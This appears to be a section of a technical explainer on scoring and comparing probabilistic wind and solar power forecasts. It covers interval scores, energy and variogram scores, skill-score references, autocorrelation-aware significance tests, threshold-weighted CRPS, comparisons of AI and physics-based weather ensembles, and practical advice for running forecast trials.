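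The interval score puts them back in order. The correct interval rarely misses, and only by a little, so its expected score is 0.966 + 0.017 = 0.98. For the other forecaster, the average distance between the outcome and 0.5 is 0.375. The expected score is therefore

0.9 × 1 + 0.1 × 20 × 0.375 = 1.65

Issuing the whole range every time would score 1, so the random single values make that forecaster's score much worse.

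### The reply, and later versions of the criterion

Wan, Xu and colleagues (2014) published a separate discussion of one of the two wind power papers. Khosravi and Nahavandi (2014) answered both discussions in a short note, which analysed how the criterion had affected their intervals and discussed alternatives. Kabir and colleagues, a group that includes Khosravi, explain that the reply changed the formula so that the penalty is added to the width instead of multiplying it:

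new CWC = average width + exp(η × (nominal coverage − empirical coverage))

As before, the penalty applies only if coverage is below nominal. A point forecast now gets an enormous penalty, which solves the problem of zero width. But the counterexample still holds, because both forecasters in it have exactly 90% coverage. Neither gets a penalty, and the values are still 0.966 and 0.9.

Kabir and colleagues propose another version, which adds the average distance of the misses to the average width and replaces the exponential penalty with a squared one. It ranks the forecasts correctly in the counterexample, with scores of about 0.97 and 1.28, but still not in hours A and B. There, the correct intervals miss by 1.25 MW on average when they miss, for a total of 46.25 MW, while the forecaster who takes too much risk in the B hours misses by 4 MW, for a total of 46 MW. The coverage penalty is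 the same for both. The criterion normally gives the distance a weight of 1. With a weight of 2, it would equal the interval score whenever coverage is exactly nominal, apart from a tiny constant, and would rank these two forecasters correctly.

To test how training on the original CWC affects real forecasts, they trained at least 500 networks with each criterion to predict British wind power five minutes ahead. The table gives averages for 90% intervals, as percentages of the range of output. The last column is approximate because it is calculated from those averages.

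| Criterion used in training | Coverage | Average width | Average distance of misses | Interval score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original CWC | 90.1% | 4.6 | 2.1 | 8.7 |
| Interval score plus coverage error | 90.3% | 6.9 | 0.4 | 7.6 |
| Kabir and colleagues' version | 90.2% | 6.0 | 0.6 | 7.1 |

The CWC produced the narrowest intervals, but they missed the actual values by far more. Kabir and colleagues observe that networks trained only on coverage and width tend to keep intervals narrow in critical situations and miss sudden changes by a wide margin. Those are the worst hours for a grid operator to get wrong. The networks trained partly on the interval score did not get the best interval score, perhaps because the training method, which searches at random, did not find the best settings.

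Researchers continued to use the CWC after 2014. *Deep interval prediction model with gradient descend optimization method* (2019), a wind power paper, gives an example in which one set of intervals has a CWC of 1.212 and another has a CWC of 0.300, although the two sets have similar coverage and the first is much narrower. The paper proposes modifying the CWC rather than abandoning it.

The criterion also has recent support from *Evaluating the Quality of the Quantified Uncertainty for (Re)Calibration of Data-Driven Regression* (Wibbeke, Rohjans and colleagues, 2025), which compared 13 measures on 26 datasets and named the CWC as one of the two most dependable. The study tested whether the measures ranked forecasts consistently, including deliberately miscalibrated ones. That is useful evidence about ordinary forecasts, but it doesn't address Pinson and Tastu's objection that a forecaster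 could get a better score by issuing worse intervals. The risk is greatest in training, because an algorithm that minimises the CWC will find such intervals if they exist. *Distribution-Aware Conformal Prediction* (2026) mentions the CWC but favours the interval score, which is proper and penalises misses in proportion to their distance from the interval. The interval score is also easier to calculate, so there seems little reason to choose the CWC for new work.

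### Why shortest intervals are harder to score

The interval score rewards central intervals, so it is unfair to a forecaster who was asked for the shortest one. On the calm night described earlier, the central 90% interval runs from about 1 to 31 MW and the shortest from 0 to 27 MW. Each is correct if it is the interval the forecaster was asked for, but the central interval has an expected score of 33.5 and the shortest 35.8, where lower is better.

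A different score cannot solve this in general. Brehmer and Gneiting prove that no score makes honest reporting of the shortest interval the unique best choice for a wide class of distributions. Their argument, with the numbers converted to MW, uses two forecasts:

- Forecast 1 gives a 90% chance of 0 to 10 MW and a 10% chance of 20 to 50 MW. Its shortest 90% interval is 0 to 10 MW.
- Forecast 2 gives a 90% chance of 0 to 20 MW and a 10% chance of 20 to 50 MW. Its shortest 90% interval is 0 to 20 MW.

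Output is equally likely to be anywhere within each range. If a suitable score existed, the interval from 0 to 10 MW would have a strictly better expected score under forecast 1 than the interval from 0 to 20 MW. Mixing in a tiny share of forecast 2, say one part in a million, changes expected scores only slightly, so 0 to 10 MW would still score better if the share is small enough. But the range from 0 to 10 MW now contains slightly less than 90% of the probability, and the next 10 MW contain exactly the missing amount. The shortest 90% interval is therefore 0 to 20 MW, however small the share, and the score would reward the wrong interval.

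This proof relies on distributions with gaps or flat stretches. It is still unknown whether a suitable score exists for smooth distributions that give every value some probability, such as mixtures of normal curves.

Scoring becomes possible again if the user fixes the width instead of the coverage. A modal interval is the range of a given width that is most likely to contain the outcome, such as a 20 MW range for tomorrow at noon. The score is 1 for a miss and 0 for a hit, and Brehmer and Gneiting show that essentially no other score works. They recommend central intervals when the coverage is stated. Below the shutdown speed, central intervals also convert directly from wind speed to power, as medians do, but the shortest interval for wind speed does not generally become the shortest one for power.

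### A curve instead of a single score

The interval score judges one coverage level at a time, while different users may want 50%, 90% or 99% intervals. Milanesi, Capelletti and colleagues (2026), in *An Interval–Score ROC Curve for Assessment, Calibration and Ensembling of Probabilistic Forecasts*, propose plotting a forecaster's whole family of central intervals. Each point on their curve shows the average width at one nominal level and the average distance by which outcomes miss, counting hits as zero. For hour B and a correct forecast, the curve is

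average miss = (80 − width)² / 320

The 90% interval is 72 MW wide and has an average miss of 0.2 MW. Points with the same interval score lie on a straight line with slope −α/2, so the best interval for a given α is at the point where the lowest such line touches the curve.

Milanesi and colleagues prove that no forecaster with the same information can get below the curve of the true distribution. In Pinson and Tastu's counterexample, the uninformative forecaster has an average width of 0.9 and an average miss of 0.0375. A central interval of the same width, from 0.05 to 0.95, has an average miss of only 0.007 but contains just 73% of outcomes. The uninformative forecaster therefore does better on coverage, even though its average miss is five times as large.

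If one forecaster's curve is below another's everywhere, every user who chooses the best interval for their own α should prefer that forecaster. If the curves cross, one forecaster may be better for narrow intervals and the other for wide ones, and a user can combine the two.

The curve does not show whether the nominal levels are right. A normal distribution and a Laplace distribution, which has a sharper peak and heavier tails, have identical curves if they have the same median and neither changes from hour to hour. Both produce the same set of intervals, but the normal forecast's 90% interval has a different nominal level in the Laplace forecast. Milanesi and colleagues correct the nominal levels afterwards by choosing the interval with the lowest score for each α. This reverses the usual order of checking calibration before sharpness, and users would need to make the correction on past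 data and test it on new data. The published examples are all simulated, so it is unknown how much the curve would add for a real wind farm.

### Intervals for a whole day

A battery operator may need output to stay within a planned range all day. Hourly intervals don't guarantee that, since 24 independent 90% intervals would all contain the actual output on only 8% of days.

A simultaneous band is a set of ranges, one for each hour, that should contain the entire path of output with the stated probability. The simplest way to build a 90% band for 24 hours is to divide the 10% risk of a miss equally among the hours, which leaves 0.42% for each. The chance of at least one miss is never more than the sum of the hourly chances, so the band contains the whole path with at least 90% probability, however the hours are related. But it can be wider than necessary. If errors are normally distributed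 with a standard deviation of 10 MW, the range for each hour grows from ±16.4 MW, which covers a single hour with 90% probability, to ±28.7 MW. If all 24 errors were always identical, ±16.4 MW would be enough for the whole day.

Real days are somewhere in between, and the forecaster can use scenarios to estimate where. The forecaster can draw 1,000 complete paths from the joint forecast and widen all the hourly ranges together until 900 of the paths lie entirely inside the band. The band is reliable only if the scenarios have the right relationship between hours as well as the right distribution for each hour.

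### Scoring scenarios

Averaging an hourly score over the day can't test that relationship. Two forecasters with the same 24 hourly distributions have the same average CRPS, even if one produces smooth paths and the other produces paths that jump up and down at random. The energy score, which Gneiting and Raftery proposed, extends the CRPS to complete paths:

energy score = E‖X − y‖ − ½ E‖X − X′‖

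Here y is the path that occurred, and X and X′ are two independent scenarios. The distance ‖·‖ is the square root of the sum of squared differences over all hours. For a single hour, the formula reduces to the CRPS. The energy score is strictly proper, so with unlimited data the correct joint distribution gets the best average score.

The energy score's weakness is that it responds only slightly to errors in the correlation between hours. Suppose the outputs of two consecutive hours are normally distributed, each with a standard deviation of 10 MW, and have a correlation of 0.8. The correct forecast has an expected energy score of 8.43 MW. A forecast that treats the two hours as independent scores 8.68 MW, only 3% worse, although its scenarios would be useless for planning a battery. Over a few months of data, chance could easily hide such a small difference.

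Michael Scheuerer and Thomas Hamill introduced the variogram score in 2015 to detect these errors. It compares the observed differences between hours with the forecast ones:

variogram score = sum over pairs of hours i and j of wᵢⱼ × (|yᵢ − yⱼ|ᵖ − E|Xᵢ − Xⱼ|ᵖ)²

The user chooses the weights wᵢⱼ and the power p, which is often 0.5. With p = 1 and a weight of 1 for the single pair in the example, the correct forecast has an expected score of 14.5 and the independent one has 53.4.

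But the variogram score uses only differences between hours, so adding 20 MW to every hour of every scenario leaves it unchanged. It is therefore proper but not strictly proper, and a forecast that is badly biased all day can get a perfect score. The choice of weights also affects the ranking, since differences between distant hours are harder to predict and can outweigh those between neighbouring ones. It makes sense to also compute the CRPS for each hour, which would expose the bias.

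### Bands for the rest of the day in Texas

*Nearest Neighbor Functional Curve Completion for Intraday Probabilistic Revisions* (Terrén-Serrano and Ludkovski, 2026) shows how badly ordinary intervals can fail over many hours. The study updates a day-ahead forecast at 6 am, noon or 6 pm, when part of the day's output is already known. For each update, it finds 150 past curves with similar output so far, a similar day-ahead forecast, a similar season and a nearby location. It then blends these curves with their day-ahead forecasts to get possible paths for the remaining hours, in five-minute steps.

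Terrén-Serrano and Ludkovski built several kinds of band from the same paths. The ordinary band takes quantiles separately at each time. The adjusted envelope ranks whole paths by how central they are and covers the full range of the most central ones. The researchers used data from other wind farms to choose how many paths to keep. A third kind, the projection envelope, keeps the paths closest to the average forecast. The table gives results for 90% bands at individual wind farms.

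| Band | Share of whole paths contained | Average interval score |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 28 to 51% | Lowest |
| Projection envelope | 68 to 82% | 4 to 7% higher |
| Adjusted envelope | 74 to 88% | 4 to 7% higher |

All three contained close to 90% of the individual five-minute values. There are 216 such values from 6 am to midnight, so if they were independent, an ordinary band would almost never contain the whole path. At that update it contained 28% of the paths, which shows how strongly errors persist from one moment to the next, but this is still far too low for someone who has to commit for the whole day.

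The interval score is lowest for the correct central interval at each separate time, and it does not measure whether a band contains the whole path. The ordinary band's lower score is therefore not evidence against the envelopes.

Even the adjusted envelope never reached 90%. It already included all 150 paths, so it could not widen further, and on some days the real output still went outside it. A larger or better-chosen set of past days might help.

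These figures come from a model of the Texas grid, with output simulated from the weather of 2017 and 2018. Terrén-Serrano and Ludkovski tuned the method on ten farms and tested it on ten others in the same year, so both groups shared much of the same weather. They also corrected the bias in each year's day-ahead forecasts using outcomes from the same year. Both choices probably make the results look somewhat better than they would in live use. In a further test on real output from five Texas regions in 2025, the ordinary bands again did very poorly at containing whole paths.

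## Deciding whether one forecaster is better than another

Average scores are comparable only if they cover the same hours. Suppose hours A and B are equally common and two forecasters always issue the correct distribution, so each has an average CRPS of 8.33 MW. If one stops forecasting half of the B hours, its average falls to 6.67 MW, which looks like a 20% improvement. Möhrlen, Zack and colleagues (2019), in *Recommended Practices for Selecting Renewable Power Forecasting Solutions*, warn that providers can easily guess which periods will be difficult and skip them.

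Messner and colleagues advise dropping an hour from every forecaster's record if any forecast for it is missing. This makes the comparison fair, but it also removes the difficult hours, which often matter most to the user. In a trial, it is probably better to fill each gap with a crude default forecast and score that, so that no forecaster gains by leaving hours out.

### Skill scores and the choice of reference

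A CRPS of 5 MW may be excellent at one farm and poor at another. A skill score therefore compares a forecaster's average score S with the average score S_ref of a reference forecast for the same hours:

skill score = 1 − S / S_ref

A perfect forecast has a skill score of 1, a forecast as good as the reference has 0, and a worse one has a negative value. The formula assumes that a perfect forecast has an underlying score of zero. The logarithmic score has no finite best value, so users can compare differences in that score but not ratios.

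The usual references are persistence and climatology, which is the long-run distribution of past outcomes. Which one is harder to beat depends on the lead time. Suppose output has variance σ², and its correlation with output at the time of issue is ρ. The mean squared errors are

persistence: 2(1 − ρ)σ²

climatology (the long-run mean): σ²

best linear mix of the two: (1 − ρ²)σ²

Persistence beats climatology only if ρ is above 0.5. Messner and colleagues note that wind power has very little autocorrelation beyond one day. If ρ is 0.1, a forecaster with a mean squared error of 0.9σ² has a skill score of 50% against persistence but only 10% against climatology. A large skill score against day-ahead persistence is therefore weak evidence of a good forecast. For a company considering a new forecast, the most useful reference is the forecast it already uses.

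Night hours can also inflate skill scores for solar power. Suppose half of all hours are dark, a plant averages 40 MW in daylight, and a forecaster's mean absolute error is 10 MW by day and zero at night. A reference that accounts for the time of day might have errors of 12.5 MW by day and zero at night. The skill score is then 20% with or without the night hours, although including them halves both average errors. But a reference that forecasts the overall mean of 20 MW at all hours is wrong by 20 MW at night and by at least 20 MW on average by day. Against that reference, the forecaster's skill score over all hours is at least 75%.

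Curtailment can have the opposite effect. Suppose a forecaster's average error is normally 8 MW and that of persistence is 10 MW, which gives a skill score of 20%. In one hour in ten, the grid operator holds the farm at a constant low output. Persistence is then almost exactly right, while a forecast based on the wind might be 40 MW too high. The forecaster's average error rises to 11.2 MW, that of persistence falls to 9 MW, and the skill score drops to −24%. Messner and colleagues recommend removing curtailed hours if the user wants to know how much power was available. A user who needs to forecast actual deliveries should keep those hours, but report the errors from unexpected curtailment separately.

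### How 200 hours gave the wrong ranking

Even a fair comparison can pick the wrong forecaster by chance. Messner and colleagues showed this with the models they had fitted to data from an Australian wind farm. Over all 6,789 test hours, the model fitted to absolute error had the lower mean absolute error, as it should. Over the first 200 hours, the model fitted to squared error did better:

| Model fitted to | Mean absolute error, first 200 hours | Mean absolute error, all 6,789 hours |
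|---|---|---|
| Squared error | **12.93%** | 14.27% |
| Absolute error | 13.97% | **13.54%** |

These 200 hours cover only about eight days, so a few weather systems could have decided the result. A longer period doesn't necessarily help if it contains few forecasts. At one forecast a day, collecting 200 takes more than six months.

Comparing forecasters hour by hour removes some of the noise, because difficult weather usually raises all their errors. When Messner and colleagues took ten samples of 400 hours, the ranges of the models' mean squared errors overlapped. But the model fitted to the 0.3 quantile scored worse than the squared-error model in every sample, typically by about 30%.

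### The Diebold-Mariano test

Francis Diebold and Roberto Mariano proposed the standard test for such differences in 1995. For each hour t, the user subtracts one forecaster's score from the other's to get a difference dₜ. With an average difference d̄ over N hours, the test statistic is

DM = d̄ / √((γ₀ + 2γ₁ + 2γ₂ + …) / N)

Here γ₀ is the variance of the differences, and γₖ is the covariance between differences k hours apart. The sum should include enough terms to capture the important autocorrelation. If the forecasters are equally good and N is large, the statistic falls outside ±1.96 about 5% of the time.

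A simple paired test uses only the variance of the differences, γ₀, and so assumes the hourly differences are independent. But if one forecaster misjudges a weather front, its forecasts may be worse than the other's for the next ten hours too. Suppose the average difference over 1,000 hours is 0.3 MW, with a standard deviation of 4 MW. The simple test gives a statistic of 2.4, which looks significant. If the correlation between differences is 0.8 one hour apart, 0.64 two hours apart and so on, the correct statistic is only 0.8, because the 1,000 hours contain about as much information as 111 independent ones.

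On the full Australian test data, the difference in squared error between the first two models had a p-value of 0.98. A p-value is the probability of a difference at least as large as the one observed if the forecasters are equally good, so a value this high gives no reason to prefer either model on squared error. For the model fitted to the 0.3 quantile, the p-value was about one in a hundred million.

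Messner and colleagues also simulated a live trial of a new model that used wind direction as well as wind speed. On a year of past data, the model had reduced the mean absolute error by about 2%. The table shows how the evidence built up during the trial.

| Weeks of data | Reduction in mean absolute error | p-value |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | −0.2% | 0.850 |
| 5 | 2.3% | 0.149 |
| 10 | 1.5% | 0.183 |
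| 15 | 3.1% | 0.005 |
| 30 | 1.9% | 0.027 |
| 45 | 2.4% | 0.002 |

In the first 30 weeks, the new model did better in 17, the old one in eight, and they tied in five. A user who checks the p-value every week and stops as soon as it drops below 0.05 will too often declare a winner between equal forecasters. Fixing the length of the trial in advance is safer. Even a statistically significant gain of 2% may not cover the cost of switching.

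### Resampling in blocks

A bootstrap shows how much a skill score could vary by chance. The user draws N hours at random from the record, allowing repeats, and recalculates the skill score. Doing this many times gives a range of values. But drawing single hours breaks up runs of similar errors, so the range is too narrow, just as the simple test overstated the certainty of its result.

A block bootstrap instead draws stretches of consecutive hours and joins them. It should draw the same stretches for both forecasters so that their scores stay paired. *Uncertainty Quantification in Forecast Comparisons* (Pohle, Zahn and Lerch, 2026) suggests a block length of three times the fourth root of N, with the root rounded down before multiplying, and recommends trying other lengths as well.

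For 1,000 hours, this rule gives blocks of 15 hours. In the example above, these would recover only about 85% of the true standard error, because some of the correlation lasts longer than a block. Blocks of 72 hours would recover about 97%, but the record contains only about 14 of them, so the estimate would be less stable. Möhrlen and colleagues write that weather is typically highly correlated over three to four days, so the longer blocks seem safer for hourly data.

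### Confidence bands for many skill scores

Users rarely make just one comparison. They may compare several forecasters at dozens of lead times, and some differences will look significant by chance. If 31 skill scores each have an independent 90% confidence interval, the chance that all 31 intervals contain the true values is only about 4%.

Pohle and colleagues address this with confidence bands designed to contain all the true skill scores together with 90% probability. They recommend the Bonferroni band, which splits the 10% risk equally among the scores, as in the simple band for a whole day. With J scores, each interval extends z standard errors on either side of the estimate, where z is the normal quantile at level 1 − 0.1 / (2J). For one score z is 1.64, and for 31 scores it is 2.95, which makes each interval about 80% wider. The standard errors come from a block bootstrap. In simulations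 with strong autocorrelation, the bands contained all the true values less often than intended, especially in small samples, but they did far better than separate intervals.

They used the bands to compare two sets of temperature forecasts for Europe in 2022, at 31 lead times. One set came from ECMWF's physics-based ensemble and the other from Pangu-Weather, an AI model that gives only point forecasts, which a statistical method had turned into distributions. The AI-based forecasts were significantly better up to about 100 hours ahead, and the physics-based ones beyond about 150 hours. Between those lead times, the comparison was inconclusive.

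### Why scoring only the extreme hours goes wrong

If a grid operator cares most about storms and scores forecasters only on the hours when one came, it rewards anyone who always forecasts a storm. Lerch and colleagues analysed this problem, known as the forecaster's dilemma, in 2017.

In hour B, output is equally likely to be anywhere from 0 to 80 MW, and output above 70 MW counts as extreme. An honest forecaster issues the correct distribution. An alarmist always forecasts 60 to 80 MW. The table gives their expected scores in MW.

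| Score | Honest | Alarmist |
|---|---|---|
| CRPS, only hours with output above 70 MW | 22.1 | **3.3** |
| CRPS, all hours | **13.3** | 28.3 |
| Threshold-weighted CRPS above 70 MW, all hours | **0.57** | 1.04 |

In the first row, the alarmist wins easily because the score leaves out all the false alarms. The threshold-weighted CRPS in the last row keeps every hour but counts only the part of the distribution above a threshold t:

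twCRPS(F, y) = ∫ (F(z) − 1{y ≤ z})² dz, for z from t upwards

The user can get the same result by replacing every value below t with t, in both the forecast and the outcome, and then calculating the ordinary CRPS. If output stays below 70 MW, any probability the forecaster gave to higher output still raises the score. The threshold-weighted CRPS is proper if the user sets the threshold without looking at the outcome. It doesn't measure differences below the threshold, so users also need the ordinary CRPS to judge the whole distribution.

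### AI ensembles and record winds

*Beyond the record* (Van Velthoven, Decancq and colleagues, 2026) compared four AI ensembles with ECMWF's physics-based one over land in 2022. For each place and calendar month, the threshold was the strongest wind from 1979 to 2021. The table compares two of the AI ensembles with the physics-based one for wind 48 hours ahead.

| Score | ArchesWeatherGen | U-Cast |
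|---|---|---|
| CRPS, all cases | 19.5% worse | 18.6% worse |
| Threshold-weighted CRPS above the record, all cases | 18.9% better | 16.1% better |
| CRPS, only cases with a new record | 31.3% worse | 26.7% worse |

The first two rows are consistent because the ordinary CRPS depends mostly on everyday winds, while the weighted score measures only the probability given to winds above the record. The third row leaves out false alarms, so it isn't enough on its own to show that the AI ensembles were bad at extremes.

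A forecaster can earn a better weighted score without better forecasting the storms that arrived. For record heat, about 99% of the improvement by another AI ensemble, WeatherNext 2, came from cases in which no record was broken. Giving less probability to records that don't happen is useful because false alarms cost money, but a grid operator also needs to know whether the forecast warned of the records that did.

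The wind result also depends on which data the forecasts are scored against. The table uses ERA5, a reconstruction of past weather on which the AI models were trained. When Van Velthoven and colleagues instead used the starting fields of ECMWF's high-resolution forecast, the two ensembles' advantage on record winds largely disappeared. The comparison covered one year, and its grid, with points about 170 km apart at the equator, is too coarse to show gusts or local peaks at a wind farm.

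In *Towards Fair Comparisons of AI- and Physics-Based Weather Models for Extreme Events*, Biegert, Allen and colleagues (2026) tested older models that give only point forecasts. The researchers used the same method to convert each model's forecasts into distributions, then scored the distributions with the threshold-weighted CRPS. Two AI models, GraphCast and FuXi, were more informative about extremes than ECMWF's high-resolution forecast in most settings. The conversion used the same data as the scoring, so the results show how much useful information the forecasts contained, but users might not achieve the same accuracy in practice.

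### Near-surface wind at weather stations

Kocsis and Baran compared forecasts from ECMWF's two operational ensembles with measurements from 9,246 weather stations. The comparison covered wind 10 m above the ground, forecast one to 15 days ahead, from 13 September to 30 November 2025.

Before any correction, the AI ensemble's CRPS was about 4% worse than the physics-based one's at every lead time. Both did worse than climatology, which here meant the latest 50 observations at each station. Like most raw ensembles, they were biased at individual sites and had too little spread. The physics-based model may have had an advantage because its grid points are about 9 km apart, compared with about 30 km for the AI model.

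Statistical correction with EMOS nearly eliminated the difference between the two ensembles. After correction, both were significantly better than climatology up to 11 days ahead. The physics-based ensemble was still significantly better than the AI one for the first four days and on day 15. From day 5 to day 12, the AI ensemble was slightly better, but not significantly.

The corrected results are probably more relevant to wind power. A power forecaster normally trains a model on the farm's own output, which removes much of the local bias that EMOS removed here. A 4% difference between raw ensembles is therefore poor evidence against using the AI model for power forecasts.

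These results do not directly test power forecasts. Turbines catch the wind at around 100 m, where trees, buildings and small hills disturb it less than at 10 m. The coarser grid might matter less at that height, which Kocsis and Baran recommend testing but did not test themselves. The power curve also changes which errors matter. All their forecasts were for noon UTC in a single autumn, and ECMWF upgraded both models in May 2026.

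In an earlier comparison covering February to September 2024, the AI ensemble's developers found that it performed better in the tropics and northern hemisphere, so the ranking may also depend on the season and the choice of stations.

Users can sometimes combine forecasts instead of choosing between them. Sop Nkuiate, Evans and colleagues (2026), in *Value of Adding AI Weather Model Ensembles to a Multi-model Probabilistic Blend*, combined the AI ensemble with the British weather service's detailed physics-based ensemble, giving 80% of the weight to whichever was more accurate at each lead time. For temperature at British stations, the blend beat both ensembles from one to five days ahead, and the results for 10 m wind were similar. The weights were based on scores from the test period itself, which probably makes the blend look slightly better than it is. But the result suggests that the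 less accurate forecast can still be worth buying if its errors differ from those of the more accurate one.

### Running a forecast trial

The International Energy Agency's wind programme, IEA Wind, publishes a recommended practice for companies choosing a forecast supplier. In the 2019 edition, Möhrlen and colleagues say that an evaluation should be representative, significant and relevant.

A representative trial includes the conditions the user will face later. The guide takes a common rule of thumb of 30 independent cases and multiplies it by three or four, because weather stays correlated for three to four days. The resulting 90 to 120 days fits the simulated trial above, where a 2% difference became clear after about 15 weeks. Even 120 days is too short for judging extremes, since output should exceed a correct 0.99 quantile in only about 29 hours of that period. A single season can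 also mislead, so Möhrlen, Zack and colleagues, in *IEA Wind Recommended Practice for the Implementation of Renewable Forecasting Solutions*, advise running a live trial in several periods at different times of year if a full year isn't possible.

The rules also have to prevent cheating. If nobody enforces the delivery time, a supplier can replace a forecast with a later one or even wait until the outcome is known. The 2019 guide reports that this is "not that uncommon" when a trial allows it. When one supplier asks a question, the organiser should also send the answer to all the others.

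To test whether the difference between two forecasters is significant, the guide recommends a bootstrap or a paired test that allows for autocorrelation. If the top forecaster isn't significantly better than the next, the user should not base the choice on that difference and can decide on other grounds, such as price.

A relevant score reflects what errors cost the user, at the lead times the user needs. At one station on the Danish coast, a wind-speed ensemble with a 5 km grid had a slightly better CRPS than one with a 15 km grid at 6 to 11 hours ahead (1.140 against 1.159), but the coarser one was better over the full 48 hours (1.093 against 1.124). A company trading during the day might choose differently from one selling a day ahead, although with such small differences at a single station, either ranking could be due to chance.

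The organiser should calculate all the scores with the same software. Möhrlen and colleagues report that evaluators often get surprisingly different results from the same data because they treat missing or suspect values differently. IEA Wind offers a free package for calculating the scores, evalprob4cast.

A trial is not always worth running. IEA Wind (2019) warned that users often overestimate how much they will learn, because a fair evaluation takes a lot of resources and simple tests often can't show how well a supplier handles complex problems. IEA Wind (2024) adds that trials can take a lot of time for both suppliers and users. A company that can spare only a month would probably do better to ask suppliers for a year of archived forecasts, if it can verify that the forecasts were issued before the outcomes were known.
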